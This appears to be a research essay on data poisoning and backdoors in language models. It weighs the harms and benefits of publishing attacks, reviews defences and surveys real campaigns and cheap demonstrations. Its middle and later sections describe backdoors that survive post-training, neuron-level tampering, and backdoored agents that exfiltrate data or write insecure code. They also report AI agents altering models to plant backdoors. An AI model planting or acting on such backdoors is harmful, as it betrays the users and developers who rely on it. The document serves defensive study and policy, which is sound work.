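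Small experiments are a poorer guide to whether a backdoor lasts. Hu et al. and Graf et al. got opposite results on whether backdoors last better in larger models, so an attacker who tested only a small model could overestimate or underestimate how well a backdoor would last in a large one. Results about persistence in large models are therefore harder for attackers to rediscover, and publishing them helps attackers more.

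Ozment listed several reasons why different people find the same flaw, and most of them apply to poisoning. People use the same tools, which here include open models, public datasets and released filters. They search the same small area, since there are only a few ways to get material into a training pipeline. They all start looking when someone identifies a new class of flaw. AI systems that can run experiments will strengthen the effect of shared tools, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate discoveries in cryptography suggest.

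The published papers cannot show whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway, because researchers read one another's work. For example, the similarity between Souly's and Zhang's attacks is not evidence that others would have thought of the idea independently. Herr and colleagues had the same problem with software flaws, because a researcher who finds several in one program attracts others to it.

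Rescorla's formula also needs changing to apply to poisoning. He assumed that a patch comes out on the day of disclosure and that each patch removes one flaw from the supply. With poisoning there may be no patch, so the wave of attacks after disclosure could last through several generations of models. But attackers also need fewer new methods than they do in software, where patches keep disabling the old ones. A poisoning method that nobody can patch keeps working, so another that does the same thing adds little to what attackers can already do. The papers that help them most describe methods that are cheaper, more durable or harder to detect than those already published.

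Rescorla added in a footnote that his conclusion might change if a vendor could repair flaws without revealing them. He doubted that this was practical, because attackers reportedly studied patches to learn what they fixed. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change its filters privately, without giving attackers a patch to study. For those developers, though not for users of open-weight models, a private warning may bring much of the benefit of disclosure without the attacks that could follow publication.

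### What data would decide

To learn whether publication brings poisoning attacks, researchers could copy the honeypot study's method of searching old records. They could search Common Crawl's older collections of web pages for text that matches a published attack, and compare the months before and after the paper appeared. They would also need to search for some methods shared only privately, to show what happens without publication.

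Such a search would find attackers who copied a paper closely but miss those who adapted it. It would also find covert campaigns less easily than open ones such as Poison Fountain, whose organisers want people to know about it. A rise in matching text would show that people had tried the attack, but not that any model had learned from it.

Large developers could measure how often poisoning methods are rediscovered, because they already have something like RAND's private collection. Their security teams have presumably found methods that they never published. A developer could record when it found each one and later count how many appeared in papers by outsiders who had not known of them. It could publish the percentage and the average delay without describing the methods. Outsiders would have to trust the developer's judgement about which methods were the same, unless an independent reviewer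 checked.

An experiment would be quicker. Rescorla suggested starting with a known group of flaws and measuring how often people independently rediscovered them. Researchers who had withheld a poisoning method could give several separate teams the same small models, goal and limit on computing time, and count how many teams found the method. They could vary the limit to learn how much the need for computing time protects a method from rediscovery, and give some teams an AI research assistant to see whether that protection is shrinking.

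If most teams found the method within a few weeks, withholding it would delay capable attackers by about that long. If none found it after months of work, withholding it would be more useful, provided developers could use the time to protect their models.

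## What defenders can do when there is no patch

A developer that learns of a poisoning method can check where its data and models came from, filter the data, train the model further, scan the finished model, restrict what the model may do in use, or retrain it from scratch. None of these measures removes the flaw as a software patch would. How useful a warning is depends on which attacks these measures stop, what they cost, and whether they help people who have already downloaded an open-weight model.

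### Checking where data and models came from

Developers can check a model against a trusted original, just as hashes let them check image datasets. Two pieces of research that Microsoft published in November 2026 show why they might want to.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model), either of which can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. These attacks reach a model in post-training, through material the developer gets from someone else. A developer that knows its suppliers and checks their files therefore has a chance to refuse the material.

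Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) deals with attackers who alter a finished model's parameters directly. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that the researchers had to change fewer than ten neurons, the small units of computation that make up a model, without retraining it. The altered agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations but ran the attacker's command when the trigger appeared. An attacker would need access to the stored parameters, perhaps through a compromised account or storage system, so a company's own models are at risk as well as those it downloads. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

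Someone who has the original parameters can look for such changes by comparing the two files. This is harder when a company has trained the model further, because that also changes the parameters. According to Microsoft's guidance, ordinary training makes changes throughout the model, whereas tampering of this kind tends to make large changes in a few places. Microsoft recommends comparing each checkpoint with the model it supposedly came from, both before deployment and after every update.

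Someone who downloaded an open-weight model last year can still compare it with the developer's original and replace it if it has been altered. This check takes little effort, but it works only if the developer has published an original that people can trust. It also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original, such as one the model learned from web text. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on hidden triggers, therefore calls for protection along the whole supply chain, from the raw data to the model in use.

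### Filtering the training data

Filtering training data protects only models that the developer has yet to train. Existing filters already remove most planted comments, largely by accident. When Graf and colleagues ran their test comments through the filters behind the Dolma 3 dataset, 28.8% of the pages passed the rules on features such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the language check, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality check. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. In all, 5.5% of the planted comments survived, compared with 7.2% of readers' genuine comments. This small gap suggests that the filters were removing comments in general and that the poison had little effect on the outcome.

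Graf and colleagues suggest designing filters for security. The software that extracts text from web pages could separate readers' comments from the article and either drop them or filter them more strictly. Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare snapshots of a page over time and distrust text that strangers have recently added. Few pages have comments, so developers who dropped all comments would lose little beyond whatever was useful in the discussions.

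Website owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast anyone can post. WordPress, a popular program for running websites, ran 85.2% of the pages with comments. Stricter default settings in that one program could therefore make it considerably harder to poison training data through comments, and a researcher who found a weakness in it would know to contact its developers first.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed poison meant to make a model produce gibberish but left about two-thirds of the slanted claims in place. This is to be expected, since a good rewrite preserves what the text says.

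Filters mostly work by making an attacker plant more poisoned documents. A simple backdoor can take just 250, and Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to post on between 100,000 and a million pages to get that many into a dataset. A new filter that caught 90% of what now gets through would make the attacker post on ten times as many pages. Many people would give up, but a well-funded organisation might not. Hu and colleagues are more pessimistic, and argue that a filter would need to catch nearly every poisoned document because an attack needs so few.

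### Two studies of what post-training removes

Developers post-train their models anyway, so it would be convenient if clean post-training also removed poison. Two studies from 2026 point in different directions.

In July, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text that included a small proportion of comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then gave each model pairs of answers that were identical except that the companies' names were swapped, and recorded which answer the model assigned a higher probability. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest model favoured the attacker's company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. Post-training reduced that gap from 19.0 percentage points to 2.6. For the smallest model, it reduced the gap from 18.6 points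 to 7.4.

After post-training, the amount of poison no longer mattered much either. With a hundredth as much poison, the largest model's gap was 11.2 points before post-training and 2.3 after. Gaps of two or three points may be partly noise, because there were only 20 test questions for each pair of companies.

In October, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens each, again with 0.1% of the data poisoned. They put every model through three stages of clean post-training, which turned it into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor survived and was stronger in larger models.

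| Parameters | Attacker's command appeared in at least one of 32 tries | Attacker's command appeared on a single try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

These are averages over three training runs, which varied a good deal. In the 4-billion-parameter models, the single-try rate ranged from 37.2% to 61.8%. The trigger in these tests could occur naturally in a user's own request. With another trigger, which the attacker would have to place in material the agent reads, the largest model succeeded in 10.5% of tests within 32 tries and 1.8% on a single try.

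Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try figure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The 50.9% figure is the better measure of the danger of a single request. The successes were also concentrated on some requests. If every request had had a 50.9% chance of success on each try, nearly all of them would have succeeded within 32 tries, but about 7% never did.

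Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. On a set of general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

### Why the results differ

The difference in how the two groups measured success explains little, because Hu and colleagues' single-try rates also rise with size. A better explanation is what the poison taught. Ordinary post-training has few, if any, examples containing the attacker's trigger, so it does little to correct a rule about that trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training teaches an agent how to use its tools without correcting what it wrongly learned about when to use them. By contrast, a preference for one company can affect every answer about that company, and training on ordinary conversations may well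 change those answers.

Post-training also taught Hu and colleagues' models the format in which an agent issues commands, which they needed to carry out the attack. Before post-training, the largest models produced the attacker's command in only 3.8% of single attempts. The rate was 48.7% after the first stage and barely changed in the later stages. Graf and colleagues' models needed no new skill to express a preference, so the poison's effect on them was strongest before post-training began.

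The model sizes in the two studies also hardly overlap. Graf and colleagues stopped at 1.3 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues had one model in that range, their smallest, and its backdoor worked on a single try less than 1% of the time. Only their larger models had a strong backdoor. The wording of the poison also matters. Hu and colleagues tried two kinds, and with the less effective one, the backdoor in their largest model worked within 32 tries in only 3.2% of tests. Graf and colleagues' comments were closer to the less effective kind.

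Planted opinions, like triggers, can survive post-training. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier experiments, false beliefs about California and Texas did so in a model with 7 billion parameters. Researchers could find out which of these explanations matters most by putting both kinds of poison into the same models and using the same post-training.

Neither study tested a model as large as a frontier model. Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as bad at that size but lacked the resources to check. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses higher-quality text, and nobody knows how that stage affects poison. For now, a developer can't rely on routine post-training to remove a backdoor. It can test its own procedure with the code that Hu and colleagues released, but an attacker could use the same code to look for poison that lasts longer.

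### Training a backdoor away

Further training may work better when it is designed to remove backdoors. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who suspects a backdoor but knows neither its trigger nor what it does. The defender plants their own backdoor, with a trigger they know, and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

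The researchers tried this 115 times on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Planting the defender's backdoor by itself erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's behaviour instead. Training the model to ignore the defender's trigger then removed almost all the remaining backdoors. After one version of that training, the original backdoor worked in fewer than 5% of triggered runs in 21 of 22 cases. Another version achieved this in 14 of 18 cases. The model became slightly worse at its ordinary tasks, by about four percentage points with the first version.

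The defender's backdoor was less effective on models with several backdoors. When the researchers had installed two to four, it erased only about 36% of them, although the second step again removed most of the rest.

This is the most hopeful result for people who have downloaded an open-weight model, because they can carry out the procedure themselves on a copy that the developer can no longer reach. It needs fairly little model training, but it requires skills that many companies lack. However, Huang and colleagues tested only one model, and they installed all their backdoors in post-training, so the results may not hold for a backdoor learned from web text. They also found traces of the original trigger inside a model that had stopped responding to it. A defender who never learns the trigger cannot directly confirm that the procedure worked.

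Other removal methods have had some success. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one that improved backdoor removal, without knowledge of the trigger, by disturbing the model's internal activity during training. It cautions that the result may not hold for models and attacks that were not tested.

Knowing the trigger makes repair much easier. *LLM Forensics* (2026), by researchers at the French institute Inria, examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when given a trigger. The researchers broke the models' internal activity into simpler components and suppressed the backdoor by switching some of them off. The components that best recognised the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so finding the right ones took some work. Switching off components is as close to a patch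 as anything in the field, though each person running an open-weight copy would have to do it themselves.

Anyone who finds a backdoor in a released model faces a dilemma, because the trigger is what a defender most needs for the repair and also all an attacker needs to set the backdoor off. That is a strong reason to give the trigger to the developer privately. Users don't need it, because they can stop using the model once they know it has a backdoor.

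### Scanning a finished model

A company that can't inspect a model's training data may still be able to scan the model itself. Microsoft has developed a scanner that looks for backdoors when the trigger and the resulting behaviour are unknown. Models tend to memorise their training data, so the scanner has the model generate text and searches that text for traces of poison. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. For six models with a more variable backdoor, which made them write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all.

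These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a different backdoor. Of 512 texts that the poisoned model generated, only one was related to the backdoor. The paper's scoring method ranked that text second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers. An analyst reading the top results might have noticed the clue or dismissed it. The experiment covered one backdoor and only the sampling step, so it does not give a detection rate for the whole scanner.

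A scanner that misses nothing can still create a lot of extra work by raising false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested another scanner on eight models. The scanner flagged all three that contained backdoors, but it also flagged all five clean ones. During development it had also raised an alarm over a harmless tutorial. A company with those results would have to investigate every model it downloaded or start ignoring the warnings.

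Microsoft has also had AI agents examine a model's parameters for signs of tampering. The agents could find suspicious changes, but they needed the original model for comparison to detect tampering reliably. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, wrote that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" (quoted by Pogorelec).

Scanning suits open-weight models because anyone with a copy can do it, including people who downloaded theirs long ago. Customers who use a model on its developer's servers can't access its parameters, so they must rely on the developer to scan it. AI News points out that Microsoft's scanner does not repair anything, so the main option after a positive result is to discard the model. Discarding a model is easy for a company choosing among several free ones but very costly for the developer that trained it.

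### Limiting what an agent may do

Hu and colleagues consider monitoring an agent's actions more practical than guaranteeing clean data. Whatever the trigger, their backdoor does harm only when the agent runs a command, so a defender can intervene at that point without knowing anything about the poison. A company can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its commands can't damage other systems. The company can also allow only approved commands, ask a person to confirm risky ones, or use a separate program to screen each command before it runs.

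Microsoft gives much the same advice, and adds that companies should restrict the agent's outgoing network connections and give it only the permissions it needs. In one of Microsoft's demonstrations, the backdoor ran the attacker's code with whatever permissions the agent had. An agent that can read only one folder can therefore do much less damage than one with access to a company's whole network.

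These limits protect people who run old copies of open-weight models just as well as they protect anyone else, and they take effect as soon as someone sets them up. They also help against prompt injection and ordinary mistakes, so a company may find them worthwhile even if it thinks poisoning is unlikely. But they make the agent less useful, because an agent that stops for approval every few minutes saves people less work. A person who has approved a hundred harmless commands may also approve the next one without reading it.

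Limiting the actions a model can take does not stop it from writing harmful text. A chatbot that recommends one company over another, or a coding assistant that writes subtly insecure programs, causes harm when a user accepts what it writes. Hu and colleagues call the insecure-code backdoor particularly concerning, though they did not test one. Monitoring the model's internal activity might help detect such backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites detectors that scored above 99% at telling when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. However, the researchers had built those models for the purpose, and a detector with that score can still raise many false alarms when it checks millions of ordinary requests.

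To set such limits, a company needs to know that backdoored agents are possible and roughly what they can do, but not how anyone made the poison.

### Retraining

Retraining removes a backdoor only if the developer first finds almost all of the poisoned documents, since a few hundred left in the training data may be enough to plant it again.

The computing power needed to remove poison by retraining depends on where the poison entered. A developer that finds poisoned examples in its post-training data can go back to the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, pretraining the largest model took four and a half days on 16 processors, or about 1,730 processor-hours, while all three stages of post-training took about 100. Removing poison from the web text would mean repeating both, which would take about 18 times as many processor-hours as repeating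 post-training alone. The ratio will differ for a frontier developer, which may spend a much larger share of its computing power on post-training.

Like the developer's other fixes, a retrained model does not reach open-weight copies that people have already downloaded.

| Measure | Who can take it | When it takes effect | Does it protect a copy already downloaded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the original | Anyone with both files | At once | Yes, against changes made after release |
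| Filtering | The developer | With the next model | No |
| Further training | Anyone with the parameters | After a short training run | Only if the person running the copy does it |
| Scanning | Anyone with the parameters | At once | It can show that a copy is unsafe but can't repair it |
| Limits on an agent | Whoever runs the agent | At once | Yes, against harmful actions |
| Retraining | The developer | After a new training run | No |

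### A worked example with invented numbers

Whether publication does more good than harm depends partly on how many systems defenders can fix and how fast. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much both matter.

Suppose researchers discover a flaw that can never be fixed in some systems. If they withhold it, nobody fixes anything, and attackers rediscover it at a rate of 2% a month. If they publish it, attackers know immediately, and defenders start fixing the other systems at a rate of 20% a month. The researchers could also warn defenders privately and publish three months later. Exposure time is the average number of months, out of the first 36 after the discovery, that a system remains unfixed while attackers know of the flaw.

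Let T be the 36 months, r the rate of rediscovery (0.02), f the rate of fixing (0.20), h the head start in months (3) and u the share of systems that nobody can fix. The number e is about 2.718. The exposure times are then:

Withheld: T − (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

Published at once: u × T + (1 − u) × (1 − e^(−fT)) / f

Published after a head start: u × [T − (1 − e^(−rh)) / r] + (1 − u) × [(1 − e^(−fT)) / f − (1 − e^(−(r+f)h)) / (r + f)]

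In the formula for withholding, the part after the minus sign is the average time before attackers learn of the flaw. This is 25.7 of the 36 months, which leaves 10.3 months of exposure. In the formula for immediate publication, an unfixable system is exposed for all 36 months and a fixable one for about 5.0 on average. The head start reduces both figures because, for its first three months, attackers know of the flaw only if they have rediscovered it.

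| Share of systems that nobody can fix | Published at once | Published after three months | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5 months | 4.3 months | 10.3 months |
| 50% | 20.5 months | 17.9 months | 10.3 months |

Withholding is the worst choice when nearly all systems can be fixed, but the best by a wide margin when half cannot, because the unfixable systems alone contribute 18 of the 20.5 months under immediate publication. Withholding becomes better than immediate publication when about 17% of systems are unfixable, and better than giving defenders a head start at about 25%. In this model, the head start is always better than immediate publication, because defenders start work on the same day either way and attackers start later.

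The thresholds depend heavily on how quickly attackers rediscover the flaw and how quickly defenders repair systems. If attackers rediscovered the flaw at 10% a month, withholding would lead to 26.3 months of exposure, and immediate publication would be better unless more than about 69% of systems were unfixable. At 0.5% a month, which is close to the rate RAND found for its private collection of software flaws, withholding would lead to only 3.1 months of exposure and would beat immediate publication even if defenders could fix every system. Slow repairs also favor withholding. If defenders fixed 5% of systems a month, immediate publication would lead to 16.7 months of exposure even with no unfixable systems.

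The model leaves out the option of warning defenders privately and never publishing. Setting h to 36 in the third formula gives 0.9 months for this option when 5% of systems are unfixable and 5.4 months when half are. Both are far better than anything in the table, but they assume that the warning reaches every defender and never leaks. If it reaches the owners of only half the fixable systems, and the others must wait for publication, never publishing gives 5.6 months when 5% of systems are unfixable. That is slightly worse than the 5.4 months from publishing after three months. In this model, publication helps only by informing defenders whom a private warning would miss. In practice it may also make defenders work faster, as Arora and colleagues found for software vendors.

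Exposure time is also a crude measure of harm. The calculation counts a month when one attacker has rediscovered the flaw the same as a month when everyone has read about it, which makes withholding look worse than it is. Like Rescorla's formula, it assumes that anyone who rediscovers the flaw is an attacker. It ignores partial protection, such as limiting what an agent can do when nobody can repair it. It also covers a fixed set of existing systems, although people retire old models and a published warning can protect models that developers have not yet begun to train.

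That last omission matters a great deal for poisoning. A paper on a new poisoning method endangers training pipelines. It does not endanger a clean model that has finished training, unless someone trains that model further on poisoned data. The unfixable share is therefore the share of pipelines whose owners have no effective filter or other defence. Downloaded copies of existing models barely affect that share, but they matter much more when someone has found a backdoor in a popular open-weight model and is deciding whether to publish its trigger. Many of the people running copies will never hear about the backdoor or replace the model, so the unfixable share could easily exceed 17%.

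## What published poisoning research has led to so far

In January 2026, about three months after the 250-document study appeared, activists began a campaign called Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to help poison AI training data. It is the clearest public example of people outside a laboratory acting on poisoning research.

### What Poison Fountain took from the research

In one data-poisoning campaign, website owners add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to code containing logic errors. The organisers hope that developers will train on this code and end up with less reliable models. The Register broke the story, and according to Futurism, its source said that the organisers work for major American AI companies.

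In *Poison Fountain*, a Hacker News discussion that month, commenters disagreed about the campaign's purpose. One saw it as a kind of copy protection that gives clean data to companies that pay and poisoned data to those that take it without paying. Another replied that the organisers treat AI itself as the threat. A third thought that making AI worse for a while would at least gain some time.

Poison Fountain's organisers drew on research showing that a small amount of malicious data can be enough to poison a model, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. In December, Hackaday's *It Only Takes A Handful Of Samples To Poison Any Size LLM* (2025) had already extended that claim to models of any size, although Souly and colleagues had tested no model above 13 billion parameters.

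The activists seem to have taken an idea and credibility from the study, but no method. The study tested a backdoor, whereas Poison Fountain's organisers want availability poisoning, which makes a model worse for everyone. The difference affects how much poison they need. A few hundred documents can teach a model to respond to a rare trigger because nothing else in the training data contradicts them. Faulty code is vastly outnumbered by working code that solves similar problems, so 250 documents of it would probably change very little.

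If the organisers do work for AI companies, they probably knew about poisoning without the paper. The study may still have encouraged them and helped them recruit others, as Souly and colleagues had warned it might. Keeping the code and data private did not prevent this, because the activists needed only the main result. Publishing measured results can therefore do harm too, though so far the harm seems small.

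### How far the campaign spread

When Futurism covered the campaign, it was unclear how many sites had joined or whether AI companies could filter out the faulty code. A programmer has since written *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for the forum software Discourse that uses the campaign's text by default. The add-on also includes a request that crawlers avoid the text, so it affects only companies whose crawlers ignore such requests. Its existence shows that the idea spread, but not how many forum owners installed it.

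AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported in August that a Reddit group about data poisoning had gained 46,000 followers since January. This group may not belong to the same campaign, and its follower count doesn't show how many people are poisoning data. That month, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a wider movement as partly a protest and partly a security concern.

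None of these accounts includes a measurement of damage to a model. The damage is probably limited because the campaign is public, so developers can download the faulty code as easily as supporters can and train a filter to reject similar material. Developers would also have a good chance of noticing a general decline in a model's coding ability, since standard programming tests would reveal it. The lack of reported harm is therefore mildly reassuring, although a company whose model was damaged might not disclose it.

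In January 2024, computer scientists at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a tool that artists can use to poison training data by making small changes to their pictures. An image generator trained on enough of these pictures learns to draw the wrong thing, for example a cat when someone asks for a dog. The scientists wanted to make it more expensive for companies to train on art without permission.

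Nightshade came out of published poisoning research, but it predates Souly and colleagues' 250-document study by almost two years. Its makers also released far more than that team did, giving the public a finished tool. There is still no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial image generator. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, doubts that such methods are real resistance to companies' use of creative work or to the flood of machine-made text and pictures online.

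### Misleading a chatbot through live search

Press accounts often describe a different trick as poisoning. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article about which technology reporters were best at eating hot dogs. The article ranked the journalist first and cited a championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours after the journalist posted it on a personal website, leading chatbots were repeating its claims.

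Despite Schneier's title, the article had almost certainly not reached any training data, because developers need weeks or months to collect text, train a model on it and release the result. The chatbots had probably searched the web when someone asked the question, found the article and summarised it, without any change to their parameters.

The same explanation fits the other popular examples, both of which come from products that summarise search results. AdNews reports that activists once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. Wilkowski recalls that, as late as February, Google's AI Overviews described a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath that wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese.

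When an AI search summary repeats a false claim from a web page, the search company can often correct it within a day by dropping the page from its results. If a model learned the claim in training, the developer may have to retrain it. Testers can usually distinguish the two cases by switching off search and asking again. If the false claim remains, the model probably learned it in training. Cases caused by search are almost no evidence of whether poisoning papers help attackers, because anyone who can put up a web page can get a false claim into a search summary.

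Propaganda sites are harder to classify. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes huge numbers of articles that few people read. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Seven of the chatbots linked to the network's articles, which suggests they found those articles through live search. Crawlers may also have collected the articles for training, but NewsGuard's tests could not show whether the claims came from search or training. Either way, the network was active months before the 250-document study appeared.

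### Altering a model for under $100

Priyadarshini (2026) reported in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* that Katie Paxton-Fear altered an open-weight model in July 2026 in about an hour for less than $100. Paxton-Fear lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and is a security advocate for Semgrep, which sells code-checking tools, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026).

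*Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) describes two tests that Paxton-Fear announced on X. In the first, she trained a model to write code in a different style, and it kept to that style even when she told it to switch back. In the second, she used ten training examples to make the model write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. It did so regularly, including on subjects the examples had not covered. She also found large models easier to alter than small ones.

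Antipov calls the result a backdoor but doesn't mention a trigger, a success rate or the number of attempts. If the model wrote insecure code for everyone, users would be more likely to notice. The ten examples are also not comparable with the 250 documents, because Paxton-Fear started with a finished model and chose all of its new training data. She did not have to get anything past a developer's filters or compete with billions of clean documents.

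Others have reported similar results at similar cost. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) describes altering a very small model so that it would secretly email confidential drug research to an outsider. He tested it with a dummy email tool that sent nothing. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* (slabb) describes a demonstration by ProjectDiscovery, a security company. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a November paper from Purdue and Stony Brook universities in which AI agents planted the backdoors.

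| Demonstration in 2026 | What the researchers altered | Reported cost | What the altered model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, by Kaplan | One model with 0.5 billion parameters | A few minutes of training on a desktop computer | Tried to send out confidential data |
| July, by Paxton-Fear | An open-weight model | Under $100 and about an hour | Wrote insecure code |
| October, by ProjectDiscovery | One model with 7 billion parameters | Under $50 | Stole login details when it read the trigger |
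| November, by Purdue and Stony Brook | Five models that read both images and text | Under $30 for each backdoor | Obeyed the attacker when it saw the trigger |

These costs leave out the researchers' time and experience, but the last row suggests experience is becoming less important. The researchers told two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, what the backdoor should do, and the models did the work of altering the targets. An attacker with access to such a model gains little from a researcher's code.

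Kaplan's account is the closest thing to direct evidence that publication makes copying easier. He wrote that none of his work was new and listed the papers he had relied on, including the 250-document study. But most of the others are about backdoors in finished models, which is what he built. In February 2025, Schneier (2025) drew attention in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* to an open model that someone had backdoored in a weekend, so people could already do this cheaply eight months before the 250-document study.

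Kaplan also put his code, his data generator and the altered model online, where anyone can try the model in a browser. This is the most complete kind of release, although the model is weak, as Kaplan acknowledges. He has a commercial reason to publicise the danger because his company, Origin, sells software that monitors AI agents. Semgrep and ProjectDiscovery also sell security products. These commercial interests do not make the results wrong, and the agreement between separate groups makes them more believable.

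An attacker still has to persuade someone to use the altered copy. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that buyers have little protection against this, because nobody can take a model apart and fully describe its behaviour the way an analyst can with an ordinary program. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that an altered copy has a different hash, so people can avoid it by using only the developer's original release. This works against altered copies but not against backdoors the model learned before that release, which were also part of Semgrep's concern.

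### What investigators have found in public repositories

Attackers have uploaded harmful models to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in about 400 of the more than a million models there. This code is ordinary malicious software that can run when someone loads the model. It has nothing to do with what the model learned, and a scanner can read it. Attackers who can use this simpler method have little need for poisoning research.

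Evidence of learned backdoors is much scarcer. In July 2026 Semgrep wrote that there was "no public evidence" that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Kaplan looked for signs that a government had supplied its country's developers with a ready-made backdoor, and found none. He did find research showing that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 still censors its answers when people run it on their own computers, but this censorship is not poisoning if the developer intended it.

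The lack of known backdoors is weak evidence that none exist, because a successful one stays hidden. Suppose attackers had planted ten backdoors in popular models, and defenders had a 5% chance of discovering each one. The chance that all ten would still be secret is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With a 20% chance of discovering each, it would be about 11%. So the lack of known backdoors is informative only if defenders are fairly good at finding them.

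Nobody knows how well backdoor detectors work. For *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, published in July 2026, researchers made a few hundred backdoored models and tried to recover their triggers. They assumed that the defender has the model's parameters and knows what kind of attack to look for, but cannot see the training data. An outside auditor would often be in that position, but might not know what the attacker wanted. The researchers also consider current laboratory attacks unrealistic. If they are right, a detector's success on those attacks may exaggerate its chance of finding a real one.

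### What defenders have done with the research

After the warning from Carlini and colleagues, six image datasets adopted hashes, which is still the most concrete defensive change. Published attacks on language models have mostly led to more research. Graf and colleagues, for example, used the 250-document figure to estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to post on.

*Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, which Microsoft released in February 2026, presents the research behind the company's scanner for backdoored open-weight models. The project probably began before the 250-document study, which had come out only four months earlier. It still depended on attack research more generally, since Microsoft needed backdoored models for its tests.

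Security companies have used published attacks to argue for new safeguards and to promote their own products. Semgrep cites the 250-document study in its call for independent auditors and standards for recording where a model came from. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* also cites the study, then describes the company's own defences. AISLE had altered five open-weight models to insert malicious code when asked to change part of Linux, a widely used operating system. In its tests, the models behaved normally until they received such a request, and every change they then wrote contained the malicious code.

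Government work on poisoning began before the study. NIST published its taxonomy earlier in 2025, and UK AISI helped run the study. Microsoft's advice on coding agents has a clearer link to published attacks, because Minnich and colleagues issued it together with their account of how such attacks work. It is not clear how many readers have followed the advice.

No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it changed its data filters because of the 250-document study. Some may have changed them privately, since developers have reason to keep new filters quiet. Anthropic had the results before anyone else and would have had good reason to act on them. The public record therefore probably understates the defensive benefits of publication, just as it understates successful attacks.

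### The records that would settle it

Poison Fountain followed the study by three months, and its organisers reportedly cited research of this kind. Neither fact shows that they could do anything in January that they could not have done the previous September. To show that, investigators would have to find attackers using a result that had not been available earlier, such as someone who had assumed a backdoor would take millions of documents and then planted one with a few hundred.

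Poison Fountain's organisers and AI developers hold records that would help measure the campaign's effect. The organisers' server logs show which companies' crawlers fetched the faulty code and how often, and developers know how much of it their filters discarded. A developer or a university could also train two small models, one with the collected code and one without, and publish the difference in their programming scores. This would be the first real measurement of the campaign's effect, and it would give attackers little help because the code is already public.

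Hugging Face has the most useful records on altered models. It could publish how many uploads it has removed, why, and how many people had downloaded each one. Investigators who find a backdoored model could compare it with the code that Kaplan and others have released to see whether the attacker copied that code.

The organisers' messages from before October 2025 would be the best evidence of whether the study led to Poison Fountain. If they were already planning the campaign then, the study probably did no more than help them promote it.
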